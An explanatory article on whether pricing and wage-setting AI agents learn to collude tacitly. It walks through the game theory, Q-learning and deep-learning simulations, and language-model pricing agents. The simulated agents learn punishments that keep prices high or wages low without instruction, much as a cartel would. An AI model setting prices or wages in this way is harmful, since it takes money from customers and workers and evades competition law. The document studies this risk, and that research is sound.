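# Can AI agents that set wages or place bids learn to collude without being told to?

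## What collusion means for wages and bids

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing firms let software choose their prices, wages or bids, and the software settles on terms close to those a cartel would pick, although nobody told it to. A cartel is a group of competitors that stop competing to share the profit a single dominant firm could earn. The subject grew out of online retail. Most later work starts from a simulation study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Employers and buyers can automate what they offer to pay in the same way. Most experiments still concern selling prices, so applying their results to wages and purchase bids depends on how similar these are to selling prices.

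### Why an employer can pay less than a worker produces

In the textbook competitive labour market, an employer that cut pay by 10 percent would lose all its workers to other firms. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, put the real loss at perhaps 20 to 30 percent of workers, even in the big labour markets of rich countries. An employer that keeps most of its workers after a pay cut has some freedom to choose the wage, which economists call monopsony power. The term comes from monopsony, a market with a single buyer of labour (a duopsony has two). Monopsony power exists partly because many places have few employers. Naidu and Dube also stress that looking for another job is hard, and that jobs at the same wage differ in commute, hours and colleagues, so many workers stay put for reasons other than pay.

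Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, measure the gap between pay and the revenue a worker brings in by the markdown, (MRPL − w)/w, where w is the wage and MRPL is the revenue from one more worker. If an hour's work is worth 30 and pays 20, the markdown is 10/20, so pay would rise by half without the employer's power over wages. The gap depends on how readily workers leave when pay falls. In an example from the Washington think tank CEPR, the workforce shrinks by about 9 percent for each 1 percent cut in pay, and the employer pays 90 percent of what the last worker produces. Online labour platforms look much less competitive. Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2023), in *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms*, cite estimates that the workforce there shrinks by as little as 0.1 percent for the same cut.

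An employer acting alone can pay workers less than the value of their output, so such a wage is not in itself a sign of collusion. Collusion lowers wages further, when employers who could outbid one another for staff refrain from doing so. Identifying it requires comparing actual wages with what the same employers would pay if each pursued its own profit separately.

A seller with few rivals can charge more than its costs, and sellers who stop undercutting one another can charge more still. When buyers stop outbidding one another, the price they pay falls. *Buyers Cartels Prevalence and Undercharges* (Connor, 2021) describes how a few sufficiently cooperative buyers can force the price of an input below the competitive level. Labor is one such input, so employers who collude can lower wages in the same way. Rigged bids are too low when the bidders are buying goods at auction and too high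 when they are suppliers competing for a contract.

Peter Carstensen argues in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2021) that buyers gain market power at smaller market shares than sellers do, have less reason to break a collusive arrangement, and can collude more readily without communicating. If he is right, experiments on selling prices may understate the risk of collusion on wages. He is writing about firms run by people, however, so his argument may not hold for learning programs that set wages.

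### Two employers and one hundred workers

Suppose two employers compete for 100 workers, each of whom produces output worth 30 an hour. The workers care only about pay, so they all go to the employer with the higher wage, or split evenly if the wages are equal. If both employers pay 20 an hour, each has 50 workers, keeps 10 an hour on each, and earns 500 an hour.

Now suppose one employer pays 21. All 100 workers move to it, and it earns 100 × 9 = 900. If the two employers competed only once, each would keep outbidding the other until the wage reached 30, where neither makes a profit. Neither would then change its wage, because a lower one would attract no workers and a higher one would lose money.

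Repetition changes the sum. Let the rival answer any raise by paying 30 for good, which leaves both with nothing from then on. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight (between 0 and 1) that an employer puts today on profit one period later. Then:

Holding at 20: 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ)

Paying 21: 900 + 0 + 0 + … = 900

Keeping to the shared wage is at least as profitable as outbidding if 500/(1 − δ) ≥ 900, so δ must be at least 4/9, or about 0.44. With five employers, each has only 20 workers at the shared wage and earns 200, while one that pays 21 still earns 900. The condition becomes 200/(1 − δ) ≥ 900, so δ must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. Collusion is harder to sustain with more employers because each earns less at the shared wage and gains more by outbidding the others.

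*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows that n sellers of identical goods can sustain collusion only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two firms and 0.80 for five. These thresholds are slightly higher than those for the employer above because a seller who deviates undercuts rivals by a tiny amount and keeps nearly the whole margin, while the employer gives up a full unit of it.

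These requirements are weak. If firms discount only because money earns interest at a rate R per period, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and a threshold of 0.44 means that two employers can sustain collusion at interest rates up to 125 percent per period. The five employers can sustain it at rates up to about 29 percent. Software that resets wages daily faces far lower rates per period. Slow detection is a bigger problem for a cartel. If the rival needs two periods to notice the raise, the deviator collects 900 twice, and the threshold for two employers rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

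The threat also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues require that retaliation cost the deviator enough, and that it be in the others' interest to carry it out. A wage of 30 meets the second condition because, once one employer pays it, the other can't do better by paying a different wage.

The condition does not settle how the employers would arrive at 20. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that, under the folk theorem of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including the competitive one. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economic theory has little to offer on which of these a given industry will reach. Managers can solve the problem through explicit collusion, in which they meet and agree on a number. In tacit collusion, each firm watches what its rivals do and reacts, and restraint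 emerges from these reactions without communication or agreement. Competition law mostly looks for an agreement, so tacit collusion is harder for it to address. Learning programs that never exchange a message could only collude tacitly, and whether they would reach 20 has to be tested.

### Two benchmarks and an index

Researchers compare an outcome with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the set of wages, bids or prices in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The cartel benchmark is the set that would maximise the rivals' joint profit. In the example, the competitive wage is 30, and the cartel wage is the lowest at which people still turn up for work, assumed here to be 10.

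The collusion index places an outcome between the two:

Index = (observed − competitive) / (cartel − competitive)

This measure is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark, both for prices, which colluders want high, and for wages, which they want low. If the competitive wage is 30 and the cartel wage is 10, a shared wage of 20 gives (20 − 30)/(10 − 30) = 0.5. In the simulated labour platform of Dawid and colleagues, the competitive wage is 19.6 and the cartel wage is 5.2, so a wage of 12.4 would also give 0.5. An outcome well above 0 is cartel-like, whatever caused it. Prices and profits above the competitive benchmark are called supracompetitive; the equivalent for pay is a wage below the benchmark.

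The "competitive" benchmark here is the Nash equilibrium, which leaves each firm a margin when products or jobs differ, because some customers or workers prefer that firm. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, sellers at this benchmark charge about 47 percent over cost, and a cartel's margin would be roughly twice as large.

The index also calls for caution because researchers can compute it from prices or from profits, and the two results can differ greatly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put a small untrained language model into a pricing game. Its price index was about 13 and its profit index was −1.69. The model charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned less than it would have under plain competition, which is bad for customers but is not a result any cartel would want.

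Calculating both benchmarks also requires knowing how customers or workers respond to every possible price or wage. Researchers specify that response in a simulation, but anyone calculating the benchmarks for a real market has to estimate it.

### A low wage is not yet a cartel

Suppose an outsider sees both employers paying 20, month after month. Each may be holding back because the other would respond to a raise by paying 30. Or each may be running a program that settled on 20 early and never properly tried 21. In the second case, an employer that switched to 21 would earn 900 and keep earning it, because the other's program would not react. Workers are equally badly off in both cases, and the index is 0.5 in each.

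Only the first case is enforced collusion, meaning a cartel-like outcome that lasts because rivals respond to a deviation in a way that makes it unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs kept output below the competitive level. Output was even lower when the programs had no memory and considered only current-period profit, though such programs can neither punish a rival nor take future punishment into account. Something other than a cartel was therefore keeping output down, most likely the programs' failure to learn which choices were most profitable.

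Some papers use the word less strictly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any case where learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the term for high prices as such. This is defensible because customers pay the high price whatever causes it, but what one paper calls "collusion", another may call only a cartel-like outcome.

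If the programs keep wages low only because they have failed to learn that a raise would be profitable, a rival with better software can exploit them, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimise so poorly. If the low wages are enforced, a rival can't exploit them this way, because a firm that raises wages loses money. Tran and Yu add that the two cases call for different remedies.

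Researchers disagree about which responses count as enforcement. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, require a rule that responds to deviations from a set path, makes them unprofitable, and is still worth carrying out once a deviation occurs. Tran and Yu accept any response that makes deviating unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. On their view, a program that simply copies its rival's last wage can enforce a cartel.

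In the example of the two employers, copying a rival's raise can be a weak form of enforcement. If one employer raises its wage to 21 and stays there, and its rival copies the raise, the first employer earns 900 once and then 450 per period instead of 500. This makes the raise unprofitable if δ is above 0.89. But a raise to 20.01 earns 999 once and reduces later profit by only 0.5 per period, so copying deters it only if δ is at least 0.999.

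A rival's response to a deviation can also be ordinary competition. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that a firm that undercuts a cheaper rival may just be choosing its most profitable response, and that punishment is much stronger evidence of collusion when it lowers the punisher's own profit. A record of steady wages can't distinguish the two because it contains no deviation. Researchers have to force one in a copy of the market and observe how the rival responds.

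### An agent that learns by trial and error

Most simulations use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation and an action. The number, Q, estimates the long-run profit from taking that action in that situation. For a wage-setting program the situation might be the pair of wages that the two employers paid last period, and the action its own next wage. After each period the program changes a single entry:

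new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the situation the program was in, a is the wage it chose, and π is the profit it then earned. The next situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for that situation, which is the program's current estimate of the value of future profits from there. As before, δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. Calvano and colleagues concentrate on α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

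We can apply this rule to the two employers. Both have been paying 20, and the table values staying there at 10,000 (500 per period for ever, at δ = 0.95). Suppose it also values paying 21 at 10,000. The program tries 21 and earns 900. If the rival reacts, and the table values the resulting situation at only 2,000, the entry for 21 becomes 0.85 × 10,000 + 0.15 × (900 + 0.95 × 2,000) = 8,920, which is lower than the entry for 20. If the rival does nothing and the next situation is still worth 10,000, the entry rises to 10,060 and the program will choose 21 again. So a program can learn to respect a threat without any concept of a threat or a rival, but only if it tries 21 often enough when the rival's reaction is reasonably stable.

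The program explores by picking an action at random with probability ε; otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β sets the speed. With β = 0.000004, the value they study most closely, the program still acts at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and under 2 percent of the time after a million. Learning is slow because each period updates only one of the 3,375 entries in their baseline market, and because the rival is also experimenting. Typical runs need hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle, which is too many for any employer to run with live wages.

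### An agent that reads and writes

A language-model agent skips that phase. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, which receives instructions and market history as text and answers with a wage, bid or price. In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, each period begins with a new prompt containing the goal, the firm's cost per unit and a price ceiling. The prompt also lists every firm's price and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the prompt includes the plans and insights the agent wrote one period earlier. The model returns an explanation of its reasoning, new notes for its next turn, and a price. Nobody tells the model the formula that governs demand or that its competitor is also a machine. The agents have no channel to each other except their prices. A version for employers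 would replace prices with wages and units sold with workers hired.

In this research, "without instruction" means only that the agent isn't told how to treat rivals or given any hint that restraint might be wise. It is still told to earn profit. Fish and colleagues tell their agents to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". One of their two prompts adds that undercutting the competitor usually sells more, which if anything encourages competition. The prompt that Tran and Yu use in their trading market never mentions competition, collusion or punishment. A Q-learning program receives only a profit figure after each period.

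The designer still has a good deal of influence. The designer chooses how much weight the agent gives to future profits, and in the two-employer example no threat could hold the wage at 20 if δ were below 0.44. The designer also chooses whether to show the agent its rival's past wages, without which it could not react to a raise. A language model, moreover, is trained on a large amount of text before it sets its first price. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments wrote about avoiding price wars, which nobody had mentioned to them, and we don't yet know which part of the training produced that caution.

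## Simulated sellers that learn prices by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues designed their simulation to test whether Q-learning programs learn enforced collusion or only charge high prices because neither program has learned to undercut the other. Their programs set selling prices, while those of Dawid and colleagues set wages.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. Each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. If seller i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, the share of customers who buy from i is:

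shareᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) + e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1)

Here 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 measures how different the products are. With a smaller number there, customers would switch between products more readily. The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. The formula implies a competitive price of 1.473 and a cartel price of 1.925. About 6 percent of customers buy nothing at the competitive price, and 27 percent at the cartel price.

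In each period, both programs simultaneously choose from 15 equally spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Each remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. A session ends once neither program has changed its preferred price in any of these situations for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. For combinations in the middle of that range, sessions averaged 850,000 periods.

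The collusion index, computed from profits, was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range, and 0.85 for the combination studied most closely. Prices moved less of the way toward the cartel level than profits did. When both sellers charge 1.78, a common result, the profit index is 0.87 but the price index is 0.68, because profit changes little as the price approaches the cartel level.

Collusion weakened with more sellers, and the profit index fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of that fall seems to come from poorer learning. A third seller raises the number of entries in each program's table from 3,375 to about 50,000, and when the researchers let three programs explore for longer, the index rose to about 0.75. Unpredictable demand and unequal costs lowered the index moderately. The largest drop, to below 0.60, came when a seller entered and left the market at random, in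 which case punishments were mild and undercutting was often profitable.

Two control experiments by Calvano and colleagues address the doubt raised by Waltman and Kaymak's earlier simulation, in which programs restricted output even though they could not punish anyone. When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, the profit index fell close to what the coarse price grid can produce by itself (up to 0.12). Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16. The index rose slightly at still lower values, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. These programs therefore price roughly competitively when collusion can't work, so it is hard to dismiss their high prices as a general failure to learn.

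### What happens after a forced price cut

To see what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues took the trained programs and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. If both charge 1.78, the most profitable cut is to about 1.60, which raises that program's profit for the period by roughly 10 percent. In the next period, the rival drops its price to about 1.54. The first program, now free to choose again, also sets a low price, just above its rival's. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods.

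The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. On average, it cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, which equals 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit at a discount factor of 0.95.

After a cut to 1.60, the rival's drop to 1.54 could be a punishment or just a competitive reply, since the market's formula puts the most profitable one-period reply at about 1.53. Small cuts are more informative. If the deviator goes only to 1.74, the most profitable reply is about 1.59, yet the rival still drops to around 1.54. Calvano and colleagues make a similar argument from the fact that both programs then price below the original cut, which would not be expected of a system merely drifting back to its resting point.

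The programs never learned to punish each other with a permanent price war, because each program regularly tries random prices while it is learning. If a pair had answered every random price with a permanent price war, the first one would have left them stuck. In 92 percent of sessions, the trained pair returned to its usual prices from all 225 possible starting points.

In about half the sessions, each program's behaviour was an exact best response to the other's. On average, a program earned only 0.2 percent less than it could have, so a perfectly informed player put in its place would have gained little. These results apply only after training, and Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a rival could exploit the programs while they are learning.

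### Sellers that take turns

Competing programs rarely change their prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) therefore had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, each seeing only the rival's current price. The goods cost nothing to supply and are identical, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market. The sellers choose among seven prices from 0 to 1, and a cartel would charge 0.5.

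Klein also uses a stricter benchmark than the one-shot equilibrium, where profit would be close to zero. When sellers take turns setting prices, even fairly competitive ones can undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the cycle restarts. The benchmark is each seller's profit in this cycle, about 0.061 per period, compared with 0.125 in a cartel.

Of 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods each, 667 ended with profits above that benchmark and with each program playing a best response to the other. In 241 of them the sellers charged the full cartel price. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, the price war that followed cost that program more than it had gained from the cut. The price then returned in a single jump, but at different times in different runs, so the average across runs looks like a gradual recovery.

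The result depends on the small number of prices. With 25 prices instead of seven, the programs mostly fell into cycles of slow undercutting and sudden increases. Average profit stayed above the benchmark, but almost no run ended in an equilibrium. One program always made the costly jump upwards while the other waited, and the one that jumped could have done better with a different rule. Customers still pay too much in such a market, but the programs aren't enforcing collusion as they did in the 667 runs. The market of Calvano and colleagues was less sensitive to the number of prices, and its profit index was still 0.70 with 100 prices.

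### Programs against people

People also collude tacitly in laboratory markets, so high prices among programs don't by themselves show that software makes collusion worse. Klein notes that the programs in the turn-taking market did no better than human players had in an earlier experiment. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) put programs and people into the same market to compare them directly.

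Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 4. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Werner treats 1 as the competitive price, and the cartel price is 4. The human participants played three separate games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, each against new opponents.

| Average market price | Two sellers | Three sellers |
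|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learning programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the programs came close to a perfect cartel, and people never colluded as successfully. With three, the programs colluded more successfully only than inexperienced people, and the difference had disappeared by the third game. The programs learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable in 81.4 percent of the two-seller runs and 62.7 percent of the three-seller runs.

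The comparison favors the programs in one respect. Werner reports prices for the settings that produced the best-performing program. With two sellers, these settings make exploration fade so slowly that the chance of a random price falls to 1 percent only after about 460 million periods, while the people had 53 rounds.

Because the market is so simple, Werner could read the rule that the best program had learned. It charges 4 if all sellers charged 4 or all charged 1 in the previous period; otherwise it charges 1. Game theorists call this win-stay lose-shift. Two sellers at 4 earn 120 each per period. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180, then 30 in the one period of punishment, after which both return to 4. At a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting is worth 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5 over the two periods, while staying at 4 is worth 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234. With three sellers, undercutting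 is worth 180 + 0.95 × 20 = 199 and staying at 4 only 80 + 0.95 × 80 = 156, so one period of punishment is too short to deter undercutting. Many of the best three-seller programs did learn longer punishments, but these were usually specific to the opponents they had trained with.

Mixed markets were less collusive than the all-program results would suggest. One trained program facing one person produced an average price of 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 that two people reached over all their games. Replacing one of three people with a program seems to have made the market more competitive, with an average price of 1.32 instead of 1.86, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. In two-seller markets, programs clearly raised prices when both sellers used them. In three-seller markets, Werner finds that programs weakened competition only if most sellers used them and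 the human sellers were inexperienced.

### Too slow, and too much alike

The most sustained criticism comes from Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel. In their 2022 working paper, *Artificial Collusion*, they examined how the Q-learning algorithm works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". In the final version, which the journal *Management Science* published online in June 2026, they make two main objections.

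One problem is the time that learning takes. If a period lasts an hour, 850,000 periods take 97 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that the problem goes beyond computing speed, because profit that arrives so late is irrelevant to the firm's own objective. A program with a discount factor of 0.95 gives profit 100 periods ahead a weight of 0.6 percent, and profit hundreds of thousands of periods ahead a weight of practically zero.

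The other objection is that the simulations assume too much coordination between competitors. All of them use Q-learning, start at the same moment, and share the same settings and list of prices. They keep using Q-learning even though, according to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Firms that coordinated this closely would probably have needed an explicit cartel agreement, in which case the software would not have colluded on its own.

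Calvano and colleagues anticipated the point about learning time. Profits in their simulations begin to rise well before learning ends, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one. But the program would then face rivals it had not trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance is a partial answer at best, since a tenth of the original time is still tens of thousands of periods with live prices.

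Researchers have less of an answer to why a firm would commit to a learning algorithm. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many sellers on Amazon and eBay buy pricing software from outside suppliers. Shared suppliers could make competitors' programs alike without any agreement between them, but that wouldn't explain why a firm keeps a program that loses to others. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, treats the choice of software as a separate game and studies only what follows once firms have committed to learning algorithms. Frick adds that, under den Boer and colleagues' own analysis, such a commitment can be stable if firms are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough. Much therefore depends on whether faster algorithms also collude.

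### Faster algorithms

Q-learning stores a separate estimate for each price in a table, so trying a price of 1.78 doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. Newer methods replace the table with a neural network, so one observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. A deep Q-network (DQN) still estimates the value of each price, and trains on random samples of past observations (experience replay). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the program's pricing rule directly, in small steps. Soft actor-critic, the method Frick uses, learns both a pricing rule and an estimate of that rule's value, and explores more where its estimates are less certain.

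Deng and colleagues and Frick both tested such programs in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues:

| Study | Algorithm | Periods | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | about 1,000,000 | 0.85 |
| Deng and colleagues | Q-learning | 1,000,000 | about 0.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | DQN | 100,000 | about 0.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | PPO | 100,000 | near 0 |
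| Frick | PPO | about 5,000 | above 0.8 |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | about 0.3 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the newer algorithms mostly compete. They argue that Q-learning lets a pair of sellers settle into a pattern of high prices because it updates from each experience as it happens, while experience replay breaks up the sequence of events that the pattern depends on. The result is less clear in their other markets. DQN reached an index of about 0.3 when the products were identical, and PPO reached about 0.34 when the sellers also had limited capacity.

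Deng and colleagues also directly tested the critics' claim about alternative pricing rules. They trained a Q-learning program against a copy of itself, froze it, and let a DQN or PPO program learn against it. The frozen program kept charging 1.75 to 1.80, while the new program settled around 1.60. At those prices the new program earned more than its share of a full cartel's profit, and the Q-learning program earned roughly what it would have under competition. This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that trained programs leave almost nothing to exploit. A program that stays at 1.80 while its rival sells at 1.60 has not learned an effective punishment, so Deng and colleagues' Q-learning programs had probably learned less thoroughly than those of Calvano and colleagues. Their lower index of 0.6 also suggests this. A firm that bought a Q-learning program couldn't easily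 tell whether a rival could exploit it in this way.

Frick's results are slightly more favourable to the collusion hypothesis. Soft actor-critic programs settled in about 50,000 periods, one-twentieth of the time Q-learning needs. With hourly prices that is still about six years, whereas Frick reports that margins rose over a couple of years at German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. The programs' average profit index was 0.3. Two sellers picking prices at random from the allowed range would get 0.4, because most of that range lies above the competitive price.

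A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of Frick's tests. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The 36 percent figure is weak evidence that the programs learned to punish cuts, because the share was already 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and a cut could gain little. The behaviour of the successful pairs is better evidence. They answered a cut with one period of low prices, then matched each other's increases until the old price returned, much like the Q-learning programs. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83 percent were also unprofitable when they lasted five.

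The two studies reached conflicting results for PPO in the same market. Deng and colleagues found it near the competitive price, while Frick found it above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods. Frick's PPO programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them without provoking a response. Such prices may not last, and Deng and colleagues ran their simulation twenty times as long as Frick's. They also restricted PPO to 15 prices. Either the longer run or the restricted prices could explain the different results. Until someone varies them one at a time, these results are of little help in predicting whether another PPO program will compete or collude.

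### Which early results survive

The main result from 2020 still holds. Pairs of Q-learning programs can learn high prices and the responses that sustain them, and have done so with simultaneous moves, alternating moves and several kinds of demand. Even den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel accept that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but they deny that it does so quickly enough to matter to a firm. The finding that collusion weakens with more sellers has also held up in Werner's and Frick's markets. In Frick's, adding a third seller lowered the index from about 0.30 to 0.25.

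The early results have held up better than the inference many readers drew from them, that a more capable algorithm will collude faster and more reliably than a simple one. Soft actor-critic is faster but less reliable, and DQN in the same market hardly colludes at all. The time needed to learn to collude has fallen from about a century to several years, which is still too long for most firms to let a program experiment on their customers. *Artificial Collusion* now says that whether autonomous collusion is a potential threat "remains to be seen", which is a fair reading for algorithms that start with no prior knowledge and learn only from their own profits.

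## Simulated employers that learn to set wages

Very few researchers have simulated employers that learn what to pay. The most direct evidence comes from Dawid and colleagues, who simulated two employers competing for workers on an online labour platform. Each employer used a deep Q-network, a learning program that mostly competed when Deng and colleagues had it set selling prices. On the labour platform, wages ended up close to either the competitive or the cartel level, depending on how much of its own past experience the program learned from.

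### Two employers and 104 workers

Workers in this market care about the job as well as the pay. They are evenly spaced around a circle, with the two employers at opposite points. A worker right beside an employer doesn't mind its task. Workers further away dislike the task more, and for a worker on the far side of the circle, doing it is like losing 10.4 in pay. Each worker takes whichever offer is worth more after subtracting the pay equivalent of their dislike, or stays out if neither is worth anything. A worker produces output worth 30.

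With the baseline numbers, an employer paying w₁ against a rival paying w₂ hires

L₁ = 52 + 5 × (w₁ − w₂)

workers and earns (30 − w₁) × L₁. At equal wages the employers split the workforce, and each extra unit of pay draws five workers away from the rival. The most profitable wage for one period is 9.8 plus half of what the rival pays. Both employers satisfy that condition at 19.6, the competitive wage. The cartel wage is 5.2, the lowest wage at which people halfway between the employers still take a job.

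Everyone works at either wage, so collusion moves money from workers to employers without reducing employment. For the same reason, when both employers pay the same wage, the collusion index is the same whether calculated from wages or profits. If both pay 10, the index is (10 − 19.6)/(5.2 − 19.6) = 0.67. An index of 1 means a pay cut of 73 percent, from 19.6 to 5.2. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that workers who turn down both employers get nothing. Workers with other work to fall back on would refuse 5.2, so the cartel would have to pay more.

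Each period, each of the two programs picks one of 28 wages between 2 and 23.6. Dawid and colleagues compare two kinds of platform. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, employers post take-it-or-leave-it offers that anyone can read, so each program's input is both wages from the previous period. On sites such as Upwork, workers bid for jobs and the agreed pay stays private, so each program's input is only its own last wage. The simulated platforms differ only in this input. Standard theory predicts more collusion where wages are public, because an employer can spot a rival's raise and retaliate.

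### Learning from one period or from many

With experience replay switched on, the program goes through four steps after every period:

1. It stores a record of the situation it was in, the wage it paid, the profit it earned and the situation that followed. The memory holds the latest 100,000 records.
2. It draws 32 records at random.
3. For each record it computes a target, which is the profit plus the discounted value of the best wage in the situation that followed. That value comes from an older copy of the network, which the program replaces only every 10,000 periods so that the targets stay fairly steady.
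4. It adjusts the network slightly so that its estimates move closer to the 32 targets.

With replay off, the memory holds one record, and the program trains on it. Each adjustment to the network also changes its estimates for other wages and situations, so a few unusual periods in a row can distort much of what the program had learned.

Dawid and colleagues show that this feature matters but don't explain why. One possible reason follows from the profit formula. If both employers cut pay from 15 to 10 at about the same time, each one's profit rises from 780 to 1,040. An employer that makes the same cut alone loses 25 workers, and its profit falls to 540. If both wages have been falling together, a program that learns only from the latest period can overestimate the profit from cutting its own wage alone. A random draw from 100,000 periods will include many in which the rival paid something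 quite different, which makes the effect of the program's own wage easier to isolate. This error would push wages down to about 5.2 and no further, because below that point workers start to refuse jobs and joint profit falls. This explanation is a conjecture that nobody has tested in this market.

### Where the wages settled

Dawid and colleagues ran each version of the market 100 times for 500,000 periods.

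| Platform | Experience replay | Wage in most runs | Periods to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wages | on | near 19.6 | about 200,000 |
| Public wages | off | near 5.2 | about 100,000 |
| Private wages | on | near 19.6 | about 350,000 |
| Private wages | off | near 5.2 | about 100,000 |

Without replay, every run ended well below the competitive wage, with a small share ending between the two benchmarks. The contrast persisted when worker productivity varied at random by up to 20 percent, when one employer was more productive than the other, and when the researchers changed the learning rate or how quickly exploration faded.

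If wages changed every hour, 100,000 periods would take over eleven years. An employer that posted a new task every minute would finish them in about ten weeks, so the objection that learning takes too long is weaker for a busy platform than for a shop. It still applies to ordinary jobs, where pay changes perhaps once a year.

The number of employers limits the result more, because with four or five of them, wages ended near the competitive level even without replay. Dawid and colleagues defend their small market by citing an estimate that about 10 percent of employers post 98 percent of the tasks on Mechanical Turk. But a tenth of the employers on a large platform is probably many more than five. The result would apply better to a specialised task that only two or three firms offer.

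TechXplore's *When the algorithm determines wages* (2026) describes simulations in which learning systems set very low wages without communicating when only a few firms compete. The researchers are from TU Darmstadt, Bielefeld University and the Université Côte d'Azur. Dawid and Harting were at Bielefeld and Neugart at Darmstadt when they wrote their 2023 working paper, so the simulations are most likely a later stage of the same project and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

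The appendix to the working paper suggests that wages depend on how far replay is cut back, not just on whether it is on or off, as the table might suggest. Turning replay off changes two settings at once, because the memory shrinks from 100,000 records to one and the training sample from 32 records to one. When Dawid and colleagues shortened the memory only to 100 records, wages stayed well above the cartel level, though they fell below the competitive wage if the program also rarely refreshed the older copy of its network. Cartel-level wages therefore seem to need an extreme form of short memory. A competent engineer would have little reason to choose it, since replay is known to improve a deep Q-network's performance, as Dawid and colleagues note.

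The simulation also can't explain why pay on real platforms is low. At the competitive wage in the model, an employer that cuts pay by 1 percent loses about 1.9 percent of its workers. On real platforms, the estimated loss is as little as 0.1 percent, so employers there could pay very little without colluding. In the model, once workers' preferences between jobs are about twice as strong as in the baseline, the two employers stop competing for the same people, and the competitive and cartel wages become identical.

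### Employers that cannot see each other's pay

Dawid and colleagues call the low wages collusion, but they never made an employer raise its wage, so they have no direct evidence that the collusion is enforced. The market is simple enough, though, to calculate what an employer would gain or lose by raising its wage.

Suppose both employers pay 5.2 and earn about 1,290 each per period. If one of them raises its wage, the most profitable choice for that period is 12.4. The raise draws 36 workers from the rival and lifts the employer's profit to about 1,549, while the rival keeps 16 workers and earns 397. If the rival responded by paying the competitive wage permanently, both would earn 541 per period. That threat would make the raise unprofitable for any discount factor above 0.26, so collusion enforced by threat is at least possible on the platform with public wages.

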